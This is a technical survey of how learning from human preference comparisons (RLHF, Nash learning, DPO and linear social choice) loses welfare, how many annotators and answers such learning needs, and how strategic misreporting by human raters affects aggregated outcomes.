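| Response | Utility to 3% of people | Utility to 97% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.194 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |

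Response c is by far the best, but suppose the reference model almost never produces it. Making c common would exceed the KL limit, so training can only shift the model between a and b, which the reference model produces equally often. Response a is the better of the two, and people prefer it to b in 71 per cent of direct comparisons.

Now suppose that c appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Response b wins 3.6 per cent of these, mostly because 3 per cent of people love it, and a wins 3.2 per cent. The majority prefers a to b, but likes both so much less than c that this preference hardly affects the win rates. RLHF therefore gives b the higher reward and moves the model towards it, although a has 6.5 times as much welfare.

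The mistake would be harmless without the limit, because c has the highest reward. NLHF avoids the mistake because it compares only models that satisfy the limit, here a and b. In the family of cases Gölz and colleagues use for their full proof, the ratio is roughly e^β/(10β), or about 3 at β = 5 and 220 at β = 10. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same problem.

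The main practical question is how closely the responses that annotators compare match those the reference model produces. The example depends on a severe mismatch, which could arise if a developer reused comparisons of responses from other models. The match is much closer when the model being trained writes the responses itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match exactly. I would therefore treat the exponential result as a warning about reusing such comparisons, not as an estimate of how much welfare RLHF usually loses.

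RLHF's distortion also depends on how the developer pairs responses, and it can be unlimited at any β if she doesn't draw the two responses independently. Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. The top-ranked model could in principle be far less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

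### Guarantees for groups

Average welfare across a population can be high even when some people fare poorly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend NLHF to chatbots that have some information about each user, such as her settings or custom instructions. The developer specifies groups in advance, and the chatbot can respond differently to users in different groups.

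Training a separate model for each group works only if the groups don't overlap, because a user who is a nurse, a parent and a beginner can still get only one set of response probabilities, or lottery. Splitting people by every combination of groups would leave little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for her groups. After each training comparison, it updates the lotteries and weights of that user's groups.

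With enough data from each group, every group's best single lottery has at most F times the welfare its members get from the trained model. No method can improve on F in general, because group membership might reveal nothing about what people want. When members of a group mostly agree, the guarantee is much stronger. Let R be the average amount by which a member's own favourite response beats the group's best single lottery. The group's loss of welfare, compared with that lottery, is then at most

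(F − 1) × R

If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time, R is 0 and nothing is lost. The formula also applies to ordinary NLHF if the whole population counts as one group. Suppose people's own favourites are worth 0.90 on average and the best single response is worth 0.85. At β = 5, NLHF then loses at most 0.077, a ratio of about 1.10 instead of 2.5.

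### How bad are ordinary populations?

In the construction that forces a loss of F, almost every option is worth very little to almost everyone, and the ratio is large partly because these utilities are so close to 0. Distortion depends on where the zero of the utility scale lies, although the choice of the best option does not. In the example with 2.47 per cent, adding 0.5 to every utility would shrink the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.03.

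Less extreme populations can still lose a lot of welfare. Suppose that 41 per cent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 59 per cent value B at 0.35 and A at 0. At β = 5, A wins only 49.5 per cent of the comparisons, although it is worth 0.41 per person and B only 0.21. Choosing B therefore loses about 0.20 per person, a fifth of the whole scale, while the shortfall Pivato tolerates in his example is about a hundredth. A loss of 0.20 is close to the largest possible at this β when the chosen option wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one.

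Real ratings have produced much smaller losses. In Boutilier and colleagues' experiment with jokes, Borda's average distortion was 1.006, and the worst of the 406 test groups lost roughly 10 per cent. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then trained on part of the population and measured welfare on the rest. The comparisons always followed the ratings, which corresponds to an infinite β, at which F is also infinite. Across six overlapping groups, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under the group-based method.

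Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12 for the worst-off group. NLHF raised average welfare compared with random choice but made some groups worse off. At β = 4 the figures were similar, with 1.27 for NLHF and 1.09 for the group-based method. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so these groups may show a larger benefit than others would.

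The worst cases look unusual in these experiments, but the experiments concern jokes and coffee, where nobody has much at stake. The worst-case populations are more plausible for medical advice or financial aid, where a minority may have very large stakes.

The size of β also matters, but there is little evidence on it. In the small study where ten people judged chatbot responses twice, they repeated 74 per cent of the choices in which they had called one response much better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate implies that β times the utility gap is about 1.7. If "much better" means a gap of 1, β is about 1.7 and F is 1.2. If it means a gap of 0.5, β is about 3.4 and F is 1.8. Either value of F would make the unavoidable loss fairly modest, but this is a rough calculation from a few dozen answers.

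A more serious difficulty is that the guarantees assume the same β for everyone, and therefore that people with more at stake answer more consistently, in exact proportion. The studies of repeated questions support only the weaker claim that each person is more consistent when her own preference is stronger. They don't show that a person with a strong preference is more consistent than someone else with a weak one. Ruth might have a lower β because she is tired or unused to comparing chatbot responses. If hers were 2.5 while Tom's and Ines's stayed at 5, direct answers would win 45 per cent of the city's comparisons instead of 49.7 per cent, although nobody's utilities had changed. The unknown scale factors that distort ratings would then distort comparisons too, and F would no longer limit the loss.

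## How many people, and how many questions to each, does learning from comparisons need?

The distortion limits F and F² apply even to a developer with unlimited comparisons. With a limited budget, a developer can ask more people (n) or get more answers from each person (t). A dataset of 100,000 comparisons might come from 100,000 people who answer once each, or from 100 people who answer 1,000 times each.

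These two datasets differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose half the population chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, and the other half does so 10 per cent of the time. With 100,000 people answering once each, the estimated win rate has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. With 100 people answering 1,000 times each, the standard deviation is 4 points, because the estimate depends mainly on how many of the 100 come from each half. Asking the same people more questions barely reduces this error, but it can show that the population is split, which one answer per person cannot show however many people answer.

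### What single answers hide

In a hypothetical town, Easton, 10 per cent of people care a great deal about x and always choose it over y. The other 90 per cent slightly prefer y, and choose it five times out of nine. In a second town, Weston, the roles of x and y are reversed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, x has more total welfare in Easton and y has more in Weston. But x wins half of all comparisons in both towns, so even ten million people answering one question each would not show which town is which.

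The table shows what happens in Easton if the developer asks each person the same question several times and groups the answers by person. The results for Weston are the same, but with the two percentage columns swapped.

| Answers per person | People who choose x every time | People who choose y every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.3% |

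Two answers per person are enough to show that some people feel strongly, since only 25 per cent would choose x twice if everyone were indifferent, but it takes three to show which side they are on. This works only if people decide afresh each time, because someone who remembers and repeats her first answer will seem to have a strong preference. Asking about different pairs avoids this, but the developer then needs a model of how one person's answers to different questions are related.

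### Describing options by their features

The usual model describes each option by d numbers, called features, and treats a person's utility as a weighted sum of them. Reward models have this form in their last step, which turns the list of numbers a language model computes for a prompt and reply into a score. According to Liu and colleagues, that list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3.

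Knowing the options' features doesn't make up for not knowing how strongly people prefer one option to another. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, assume that everyone ranks every option truthfully, and that each person's weights and each option's features are non-negative and add up to 1. With d features, the worst-case loss still grows at least in proportion to d² for any deterministic rule and √d for any lottery. The case of d options, each with a different single feature, shows why. A person's utility for an option is then her weight on its feature, so this is the classical problem of ranking d options whose utilities add up to 1.

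Near-copies of an option add little uncertainty because they have nearly the same features. Ge and colleagues construct a lottery that loses at most a factor of 2√d, where d is the number of features, however many options there are, provided the developer knows the options' features. But with 4,096 features, that factor is 128. They also calculated the largest loss consistent with people's rankings in two real datasets, one of film ratings and one of opinions about abortion. That loss fell as they used more features, although the theoretical worst case rises.

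### One comparison from each person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, a developer samples people at random from a large population and chooses which comparisons to ask about. Each person's d weights can be negative, but their squares must add up to 1. The researchers measure the loss of welfare as a difference instead of a ratio.

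In this model, the developer needs only the average of everyone's weights, because an option's average welfare is the sum of its features multiplied by those average weights. One comparison per person is enough to estimate them. A comparison between two replies amounts to a direction q, the difference between their features rescaled to length 1. The developer asks each person about a random direction, records q if she prefers the first reply and records zero if she doesn't. The estimate is

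average weights ≈ (1/(cn)) × the sum of the recorded directions

where c is roughly 0.4/√d. The method works because the directions a person accepts form a half-sphere centred on her own weights. When the developer averages them, the sideways parts cancel and leave an arrow that points along her weights.

A case with two features shows how this can protect a minority. Suppose a third of users, like Ruth, put a weight of 1 on direct medical answers and 0 on brevity. The rest put −0.28 on direct answers and 0.96 on brevity. Users would reject direct answers by two to one in a vote on that feature alone, but the average weight on them is about +0.15, so they raise total welfare. The random questions mix the two features, and the majority answers them mostly based on brevity, so its mild dislike of direct answers has only a small effect on the estimate.

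This result depends heavily on the assumption about length. If the majority cared twice as much about everything, their weights would be −0.56 and 1.92, but they would give exactly the same answers. The average weight on direct answers would then be −0.04, so referral would be the better policy, but the estimate wouldn't change. The method assumes that everyone has the same scale factor, whereas the lower bound of F found by Gölz and colleagues allows stakes to vary freely. With only one feature, the method is a majority vote.

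Ge and colleagues show that their method still works when people answer inconsistently in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, but the inconsistency only weakens the signal. In Gölz and colleagues' model, inconsistency is the only evidence of how strongly people feel.

### How many people the linear method takes

To come within 2δ of the best available welfare with probability at least 1 − p, Ge and colleagues require a number of people that grows in proportion to

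(d/δ²) × ln(1/p)

for options whose features, seen as an arrow, have length at most 1. Their proof leaves out the average size of the estimation error, but including it changes only the constant, which they don't calculate. A direct calculation from their formula gives a typical error in the average weights of at most √(πd/n). Keeping this down to 0.1 takes about 240,000 people with 768 features and 1.3 million with 4,096. Even that may be too inaccurate if people disagree so much that their weights nearly cancel out.

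A developer with a short list of policies needs far fewer people. For a single option chosen in advance, the typical error in its estimated welfare is at most √(π/n), whatever the value of d, so about 300 people are enough for an error of 0.1. The factor d comes from requiring a guarantee that covers every reply a model could give.

The paper is purely mathematical. Its most demanding practical assumption is that, for any direction a developer chooses, she can find two replies to some prompt that differ in that direction. With thousands of features, many directions may not match any pair of sensible replies. Ge and colleagues leave open how much a developer can learn when she can't ask about every direction.

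### What a second answer adds

One answer per person can't show how unequally an option would treat people. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite. Every option then has an average welfare of 0, but some options delight one half and harm the other, while others leave everybody indifferent. Single answers can't distinguish these options because every comparison splits evenly.

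With two answers from each person, a developer can estimate the spread of weights across people. Ge and colleagues prove that the number of people needed for this is again roughly proportional to d/δ². The developer can then subtract a penalty for inequality, such as a multiple of the standard deviation of people's utilities, from average welfare. Halving the error bound for this objective takes 16 times as many people.

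Two answers from each person also help with estimating Nash welfare. If the largest utility is at most four times the smallest, knowing the average weights and their spread exactly would give the average logarithm of utility to within 0.037, or about 4 per cent of typical utility. If the ratio is 100, the error could be about 2, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

More surprisingly, two answers per person are enough in principle to recover the whole distribution of weights, but the bounds are discouraging. After the spread, the next quantity to estimate is how lopsided the distribution is. The bound for estimating it grows with d² if each person answers three questions, but with (d + 1)¹¹ if each answers two. With ten features, those expressions are 100 and about 285 billion.

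Asking each person whether she strongly prefers a reply can also reveal the whole distribution, although Ge and colleagues don't calculate how many people this takes. The method requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strongly", and the differences between annotation companies in the HelpSteer3 data suggest that developers can't assume they do.

All of these methods except the single "strongly prefer" question need a record of which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping annotator identifiers. Keeping an anonymous code for each annotator would take very little effort.

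### Rare options and repeated questions

Gölz and colleagues calculate the effect of limited data without assuming any features. Let μ be the chance that the rarest option fills a given place in a comparison. For Nash learning, average welfare is at least 1/F of the best available, minus an error that is at most a constant times

(1/β) × √(ln(mn) / (n × min(1, tμ²))) + ln(mn) / (nβμ²)

While tμ² is below 1, doubling the number of answers per person reduces the part under the square root as much as doubling the number of people, apart from the logarithm. Once tμ² reaches 1, each person has typically seen even the rarest pairs, and further questions have no effect. With ten equally common options, μ² is 0.01, so extra questions stop helping at about 100 per person.

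The last part of the formula doesn't contain t, so only more people can reduce it. This part probably overstates how many people are needed, because the proof allows for the unlikely case in which somebody gets the same pair every time. Gölz and colleagues note that their bounds improve if nobody sees a pair twice.

If everyone answers only once, an option that appears a tenth as often requires about 100 times as many people. Two rare options are rarely compared with each other, and the proof for Nash learning relies on the win rate of every pair.

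The error term for Borda has 1/β² where this one has 1/β, and an extra factor of m in its last part. It seems to overstate the effect of rarity when each person answers once, because a Borda score pools all the comparisons in which an option appears. Suppose 100,000 people each compare two of 100 equally common options. Each option appears about 2,000 times, so its Borda score has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Each pair appears only about 20 times, so its win rate has a standard error of about 11 points. Nash learning has the better guarantee with unlimited data, but Borda may be more reliable when comparisons are scarce.

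Neither bound helps when the options are all the replies a chatbot could give, because most of those replies never appear in the data. Learning in that case still requires features or some other restriction.

### When issues are sampled too

An AI model has to handle many issues, and its developer collects opinions on only some of them. Qiu (2024) studies this problem in *Representative Social Choice* using statistical learning theory. In the simplest version, every issue has two possible answers, and a policy assigns one to each issue. The developer draws random pairs of a person and an issue, records that person's preferred answer, and picks the policy that agrees with the most recorded answers.

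The number of answers needed depends on how flexible the class of policies is, because a very flexible class will contain a policy that fits the sample by chance. Qiu measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of issues on which the class includes every possible combination of answers. A choice among five written constitutions has a VC dimension of at most 2, because covering every combination on three issues would take eight policies. If a policy can answer each of 200 issues independently, the dimension is 200. For policies that follow the sign of a weighted sum of d features, the dimension is at most d.

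With VC dimension V, the chosen policy's agreement with the whole population is within 2δ of the best available, with probability at least 1 − p, if the number of recorded answers is at least a constant times

(V/δ²) × (ln V + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/p))

For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, learning a fully flexible policy on 200 issues takes about 155 times as many answers as choosing among five constitutions. Developers who want public input on a small budget can therefore get much more reliable results by asking people to choose among a few complete policies.

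Qiu measures agreement, which equals total welfare only if every disagreement matters equally. The theorem also treats the recorded answers as independent, so 10,000 answers from 50 annotators don't count as 10,000 independent answers. And issues must appear in the sample in proportion to their importance. If medical questions matter a lot to users but rarely appear among the prompts, a policy can score well while handling them badly.

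### How many people real datasets contain

Several datasets used to study these questions contain few people. The last column of the table gives the largest possible standard error for an estimate of the share of a population that holds some view, assuming a random sample.

| Dataset | People | Material | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 prompts rated for harm | 5 points |
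| Abortion opinion survey | 100 | 5 statements | 5 points |
| MovieLens | about 1,000 | about 1,700 films | 1.6 points |
| Coffee ratings | 3,369 | 4 coffees | 0.9 points |
| Joke ratings | 50,699 | 8 jokes | 0.2 points |

A hundred people are enough to detect a large majority, but not to tell which side is larger in a 52–48 split, however many prompts each person rates. All five samples are also far smaller than the 1.3 million people the linear method would need for 4,096 features.

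### When the sample is not the population

Every bound in this section assumes a random sample of the people whose welfare counts, and more data can't correct a biased sample. In the two-feature example, a third of users resemble Ruth, and direct answers are the better policy. But if people like Ruth make up less than 22 per cent of the sample, the estimated weight on direct answers tends towards a negative number, and a developer who samples enough people is almost certain to choose referral.

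When the sampled group differs from the population, each guarantee weakens by an amount that does not shrink as n or t grows. For the linear method, the possible loss grows by up to twice the distance between the sampled group's average weights and the population's. In Qiu's theorem, it grows by up to twice the largest gap between the two groups' agreement with any policy. For Nash learning, if win rates in the sampled group are off by up to η, the guaranteed welfare falls by up to 4η/β. With β = 5 and win rates off by 5 percentage points, that is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

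Some methods for saving money could make samples less representative. Liu and colleagues describe sending questions to the annotators whose answers should be most informative, often those with a high β. This is sensible if annotators share utilities and differ only in reliability. But if they want different things, choosing them for their consistency also changes whose preferences the model learns.

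Developers can correct a known imbalance by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. If people like Ruth are 15 per cent of the sample instead of 33 per cent, reweighting makes the sample about as informative as a representative one four fifths the size. That loss is small, but the developer must know which users are like Ruth, and those who answer must resemble those who don't. A user who lives hours from a clinic may also have a poor internet connection and never see the survey.

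## What does deliberate exaggeration do to the result?

Even a sample that matches the population perfectly can mislead the developer, because some people may answer falsely on purpose. Suppose 100 people score three policies from 0 to 1, and the developer adopts the one with the highest total. Forty-five people value A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0. The other fifty-five value A at 0, B at 0.6 and C at 1. If everyone is honest, the compromise B wins with 69 points and is also the best policy for total welfare.

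Each of C's supporters would gain 0.4 if C won instead. They can bring this about by pretending that B is worthless to them.

| Reports | A | B | C | Winner | Winner's true welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 45 | 69 | 55 | B | 69 |
| 24 of C's supporters report B as 0 | 45 | 54.6 | 55 | C | 55 |
| All 55 report B as 0 | 45 | 36 | 55 | C | 55 |
| All 55 report B as 0, and A's supporters report B as 1 | 45 | 45 | 55 | C | 55 |

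When the result switches from B to C, C's supporters gain 22 points in total and A's supporters lose 36. The net loss is 14 of the 69 available points of welfare, or about a fifth.

One C supporter who lies lowers B's total by only 0.6, which isn't enough to change the result. It takes 24 liars to erase B's 14-point lead. A's supporters can defend B by exaggerating too. If they all raise their score for B from 0.8 to 1, C's supporters need 39 liars instead of 24. But if all 55 of C's supporters lie, B loses even when all of A's supporters exaggerate.

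### Why the scale needs limits

Exaggeration would do much more damage on a scale with no top or bottom. A single supporter of C could report C as 1,000 and decide the outcome alone, and a supporter of A could then answer with 2,000. There is no best exaggeration because a larger number is always available, so the totals end up reflecting only who reported the largest one.

The median of means works well when a few honest reports are extreme, but it gives little protection against deliberate exaggeration. If 240,000 people are split into 30 random groups, about 30 liars would usually be enough to put at least one absurd number in more than half of the groups, which would let them control the median.

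A simple remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1, then add them up. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism, and Pivato describes it as a partial solution to exaggeration. Nobody can gain influence by writing larger numbers, because rescaling removes the difference. He also shows that the welfare from the winning option approaches the best available as the population grows, provided that people report honestly and that how much they have at stake is unrelated to what they want.

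That condition fails for Ruth, Tom and Ines. With only two policies, rescaling turns everyone's scores into a 0 and a 1, so the rule becomes a majority vote and referral wins again. Tom can no longer exaggerate his stake, but only because nobody, including Ruth, can report how much they have at stake.

### Why strategic scores become zeros and ones

With three or more options, people can still misreport their scores for the ones in the middle, as C's supporters did with B. A strategic person usually does best by scoring each option 0 or 1.

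Her scores matter only when two options are nearly tied for first place. Let p(a,b) be the relative chance of a near-tie between options a and b. Raising her score for a by a small amount changes her expected utility in proportion to

the sum over every other option b of p(a,b) × [u(a) − u(b)]

In a large group, her own score hardly affects this sum. If the sum is positive, every increase in her score helps her, so she should give a score of 1. If it is negative, she should give 0.

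For a supporter of C deciding how to score B, the sum is 0.6 × p(A,B) − 0.4 × p(B,C). She should report 0 if she expects B's main rival to be C, and 1 if she expects a close race between A and B. Either report exaggerates her true value. A supporter of A should report B as 1 unless a near-tie between A and B is at least four times as likely as one between B and C.

When everyone reasons this way, the scores amount to approval voting. *Preference Intensity Representation* gives a more general version of this result. A ballot is extremal if it isn't a blend of other permitted ballots. If two rules have the same extremal ballots, ignoring any that amount to abstaining, strategic voters produce the same outcomes under both in large elections. Scoring from 0 to 1 and approval voting have the same extremal ballots, which contain only zeros and ones.

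The argument can fail in small groups, where a middling score may serve a voter better than either extreme. Suppose a person values three options at 1, 0.6 and 0, and gives her favourite a 1. She thinks two situations are possible. In one, her second choice trails her last choice by 0.3 points and her favourite is far behind. In the other, her second choice will lose to her favourite as long as she gives it less than 0.5. Giving her second choice 0.4 gets her the better result in both cases. With thousands of voters, she can't predict the totals this precisely. *Overstating* reports that although people in small electorates need not exaggerate, offering them more grades doesn't much change which options can win.

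Using only zeros and ones doesn't necessarily produce a bad result. If each person honestly approves every option she values above her own average, all 100 people approve B, and it wins easily. B loses only when C's supporters withhold their approval from B because they see it as C's rival.

### Why a larger population does not dilute lying

The harm from lying on a limited scale has a simple upper bound. Suppose a share f of the population misreports in any way it likes on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone else is honest. Let W(a) be the true average utility of option a, and V(a) its average reported score. Each liar can change an option's total by at most 1, so V(a) and W(a) differ by at most f. If b is the truly best option and w is the winner, then

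W(b) − W(w) ≤ [V(b) + f] − [V(w) − f] ≤ 2f

The last step holds because the winner has the highest average report, so V(b) is no larger than V(w).

When f is at most one half, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 2f, but only if the liars value the best option at 1 and the winner at 0 and report the opposite. Saboteurs might lie against their own interests like this, but people who lie to get what they want would not. If every liar likes the winner at least as much as the best option, each can shift the gap between the two totals by at most 1 point instead of 2, so the loss is at most f. It comes closest to f when the liars are nearly indifferent between the two options, because their own gains then offset almost none of the harm to others.

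Neither bound depends on the number of people, n. Suppose honest errors on this scale have a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical error in the average is then about 0.03 with 100 people, 0.003 with 10,000 and 0.0003 with a million. If 1 per cent of people lie to get their way, the possible loss is 0.01 in all three cases. With more than about 900 people, the liars can do more harm than the typical random error.

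The developer's guarantee therefore weakens from δ to δ + 2f, or to δ + f if the liars are self-interested. In Pivato's example with 600,000 people, the tolerated shortfall is about 1.1 per cent of the scale. That shortfall could double if 1.1 per cent of the population lied out of self-interest.

These limits apply only if the reporting scale is also the common scale for welfare. If honest people like Ruth have far more at stake than their scores show, a small group of liars can do much more harm. But lies in opposite directions partly cancel, so the loss is often well below the limit.

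### When misreporting raises welfare

Strategic voting can also correct a rule that doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the 45/55 example, the Borda rule picks the wrong policy even when everyone votes honestly. Forty-five people rank the policies ABC and fifty-five rank them CBA, so C wins with 110 points, followed by B with 100 and A with 90. Borda scores B halfway between best and worst for everybody, although both groups value it more than that.

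Suppose A's supporters realise that A can't win. Each one who moves B to the top of their ballot adds 1 point to B's total, and 11 of them are enough to elect B. Their misreport raises total welfare from 55 to 69. C's supporters can retaliate by moving B to the bottom, but they have less reason to, since each would lose only 0.4 if B won, while each of A's supporters would gain 0.8. If 80 per cent of A's supporters and 40 per cent of C's misreport, B gets 114 points and still beats C.

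In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, Lehtinen (2007) found the same effect in simulations with 201 voters and three candidates. Each voter received a noisy signal of the candidates' honest Borda scores and misreported if the expected gain was large enough. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions and counted how often the candidate with the greatest total utility won.

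Strategic voting raised this frequency under nearly all assumptions, except when voters misreported for the slightest expected gain and strength of preference was only weakly related to how people ranked the candidates. The benefit mostly remained when one of the six types of voter always voted honestly. Well-liked candidates gain many strategic votes and lose few, a mechanism Lehtinen calls counterbalancing.

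Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, used a similar model with 2,001 voters. Approval voting usually chose the best candidate whether or not people voted strategically. Strategic voting raised plurality voting's success rate from about 35 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, according to a summary in Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*.

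The starting figure of 35 per cent is hardly better than picking one of the three candidates at random, partly because of how Lehtinen set up the simulations. All three candidates were equally likely to be a voter's first choice, but in some simulations one of them was much better liked as a second choice. Honest plurality ballots contain no information about second choices, so strategic voting could improve the result a lot. It helped most when voters had some idea of how well liked each candidate was, and less when they knew only how many first choices each candidate had.

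In *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* (2015), Lehtinen concludes that strategic voting is typically beneficial. The simulations support this where the voters with the most to gain are also the most likely to misreport, but they are less informative about organised groups. Voters in the Borda simulations had randomly drawn rankings, so almost no election had a candidate whom a majority ranked first. Each voter also assumed that everyone else would vote honestly. In the 45/55 example with scores from 0 to 1, by contrast, C's supporters are a majority and can elect C whatever A's supporters do.

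Giles and Postl (2014), in *Equilibrium and effectiveness of two-parameter scoring rules*, offer some indirect support for letting voters express intensity. They studied three-option voting rules in which each ballot gives one option 1 point, another 0, and the remaining option either of two fixed values, so a voter can show whether she likes her middle option a lot or a little. The rules that performed best allowed this, unlike plurality and Borda. But in every symmetric equilibrium they found, people voted sincerely, so this result supports ballots that record intensity and doesn't show that insincere voting raises welfare.

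### When misreporting lowers welfare

Ianovski and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from simulations of small panels. In most of them, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 options, and one voter knew all the other ballots and cast the ballot that gave them the best outcome. The researchers compared the result with honest voting under 15 scoring rules, generating 10,000 sets of preferences for each case. The manipulator usually lowered welfare. Plurality was one of the few rules that produced higher welfare with a manipulator, but its welfare was still the lowest of all the rules.

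The two sets of simulations disagree partly because they measure welfare differently. Lehtinen added up utilities that varied in strength. Ianovski and colleagues measured utilitarian welfare by an option's honest Borda points, so every step in a ranking counts equally. Honest Borda voting is best by definition on that measure, so a false ballot can never improve the result. In the 45/55 example, C would score above B, and the helpful misreport by A's supporters would count as harmful. The simulations also differ in the number of manipulators. A lone manipulator on a panel faces no opposing misreports, whereas Lehtinen's strategic voters partly offset one another.

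A more robust finding is that the largest losses occurred under rules that mainly penalise low rankings, with big steps between points at the bottom and small ones at the top. Rules that mainly reward high rankings lost very little, although most of them had low welfare even without manipulation. This matters for developers who want to protect the worst-off or maximise Nash welfare, because Armstrong and Mattei's formulas give bigger steps at the bottom for those aims. Such points are best for honest voters, but Ianovski and colleagues found that they were rarely a good choice with a manipulator present. Giving one point to each option in the top half of a ballot held up very well against manipulation when voters and options were modelled as positions in a space. Options near the centre were in the top half of most ballots, so the manipulator could do little except choose among them.

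Another approach is to expect strategic ballots from the start. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) trains a neural network to choose winners while a second network learns to misreport.

Ianovski and colleagues also review earlier work that helps explain the mixed results. In Chen and Yang's model of American primary elections, welfare was lowest when only members of the opposing party voted strategically, and highest when everyone did. Lu and colleagues used a model fitted to Irish election data to simulate groups of manipulators under Borda. The groups were often very likely to change the result, but never reduced the welfare of honest voters by more than 5 per cent, because a manipulation is more likely to succeed if its candidate is already popular. In Bassi's laboratory elections with five people and four candidates, plurality produced higher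 total payoffs than Borda or approval voting.

A rule's vulnerability to misreporting is therefore a poor guide to how much harm misreporting does. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) found in simulations that score averaging, approval, Borda and the Coombs rule were the most vulnerable to strategic voting, and instant runoff the least. Yet Lehtinen found consistently high welfare under approval.

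### When a majority and a minority both misreport

Opposing misreports may not balance when one group is larger. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this problem in a method that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed in work on the Moral Machine. The Moral Machine is an online survey in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. The method describes each person's preferences by weights on features of the outcome, then averages the weights to guide the car.

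Feffer and colleagues analysed a population of two groups, each of which agrees internally. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and only the direction of the average arrow affects the car's decisions. If the two arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree on about half of all choices.

Even with honest reports, the minority wins less than its share of these disputes. A minority that makes up a third of the population wins about 30 per cent of them when the arrows are at right angles, and only 16 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart. The honest average still maximises total welfare if everyone's weights are on a common scale, so the objection to it is about fairness.

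Misreporting changes the result much more. A minority of one third can turn the average arrow up to 30 degrees away from whatever the majority reports. If the majority stays honest and the true arrows are at right angles, exaggerating raises the share of disputes the minority wins from about 30 to 33 per cent. But the majority can respond by reporting an arrow turned 30 degrees the other way, which brings the average back to its own true preference and lets it win every dispute.

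Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every pure equilibrium, where each group makes one definite report and neither can gain by changing its own. When the arrows are at right angles, welfare, measured as the improvement over deciding at random, is about 11 per cent lower in equilibrium than under honest averaging. The minority bears the whole loss.

If the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, no pure equilibrium exists. This happens when the arrows are at least 150 degrees apart for a minority of one third, and from about 125 degrees for a minority of 45 per cent. Once the majority adjusts its report to offset the minority's push from one side, the minority does better by pushing from the other, so the reports never settle. A developer who collected preferences repeatedly could see the objective swing back and forth even though nobody's values had changed.

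The model lets people report their weights directly, whereas Moral Machine participants only chose between outcomes. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members needn't coordinate their exaggeration if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. They may overestimate each person's motivation to exaggerate, since a single member of a large group has almost no effect on the average.

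### How often do people misreport?

Elections provide some of the best field evidence. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters in Japanese general elections were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of those strategic voters chose a candidate other than their favourite. For the other strategic voters, their favourite was also the best strategic choice. Multiplying the two ranges implies that about 1 to 4 per cent of all voters strategically voted for someone other than their favourite.

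These figures probably understate how many people would misreport on rating scales. Under plurality voting, people whose favourite is a serious contender have no reason to misreport, but when a developer averages scores, almost anyone with a middling opinion can gain by exaggerating it. The share of people willing to act strategically may therefore be a better guide than the share who voted against their favourite, although voters in a national election have more at stake than most people who rate a chatbot's answers.

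People also adapt to algorithms that learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had 750 people use it. They told some participants that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used listening time. The first group clicked the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. The researchers controlled the actual recommendations, so the difference came from what participants believed about the algorithm. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end.

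Much of this behaviour is not dishonest. Someone who clicks "like" more often because she thinks it matters may just be making her tastes clearer. But nearly half of the participants said they acted strategically on real platforms, and some ignored content they liked to avoid being shown too much of it, which is a misreport in the sense used here. These users were trying to improve their own recommendations, so the false signals helped them. If a company pools such data to train a model for everyone, the signals will distort the company's estimate of what people like, even though nobody intended to affect other users.

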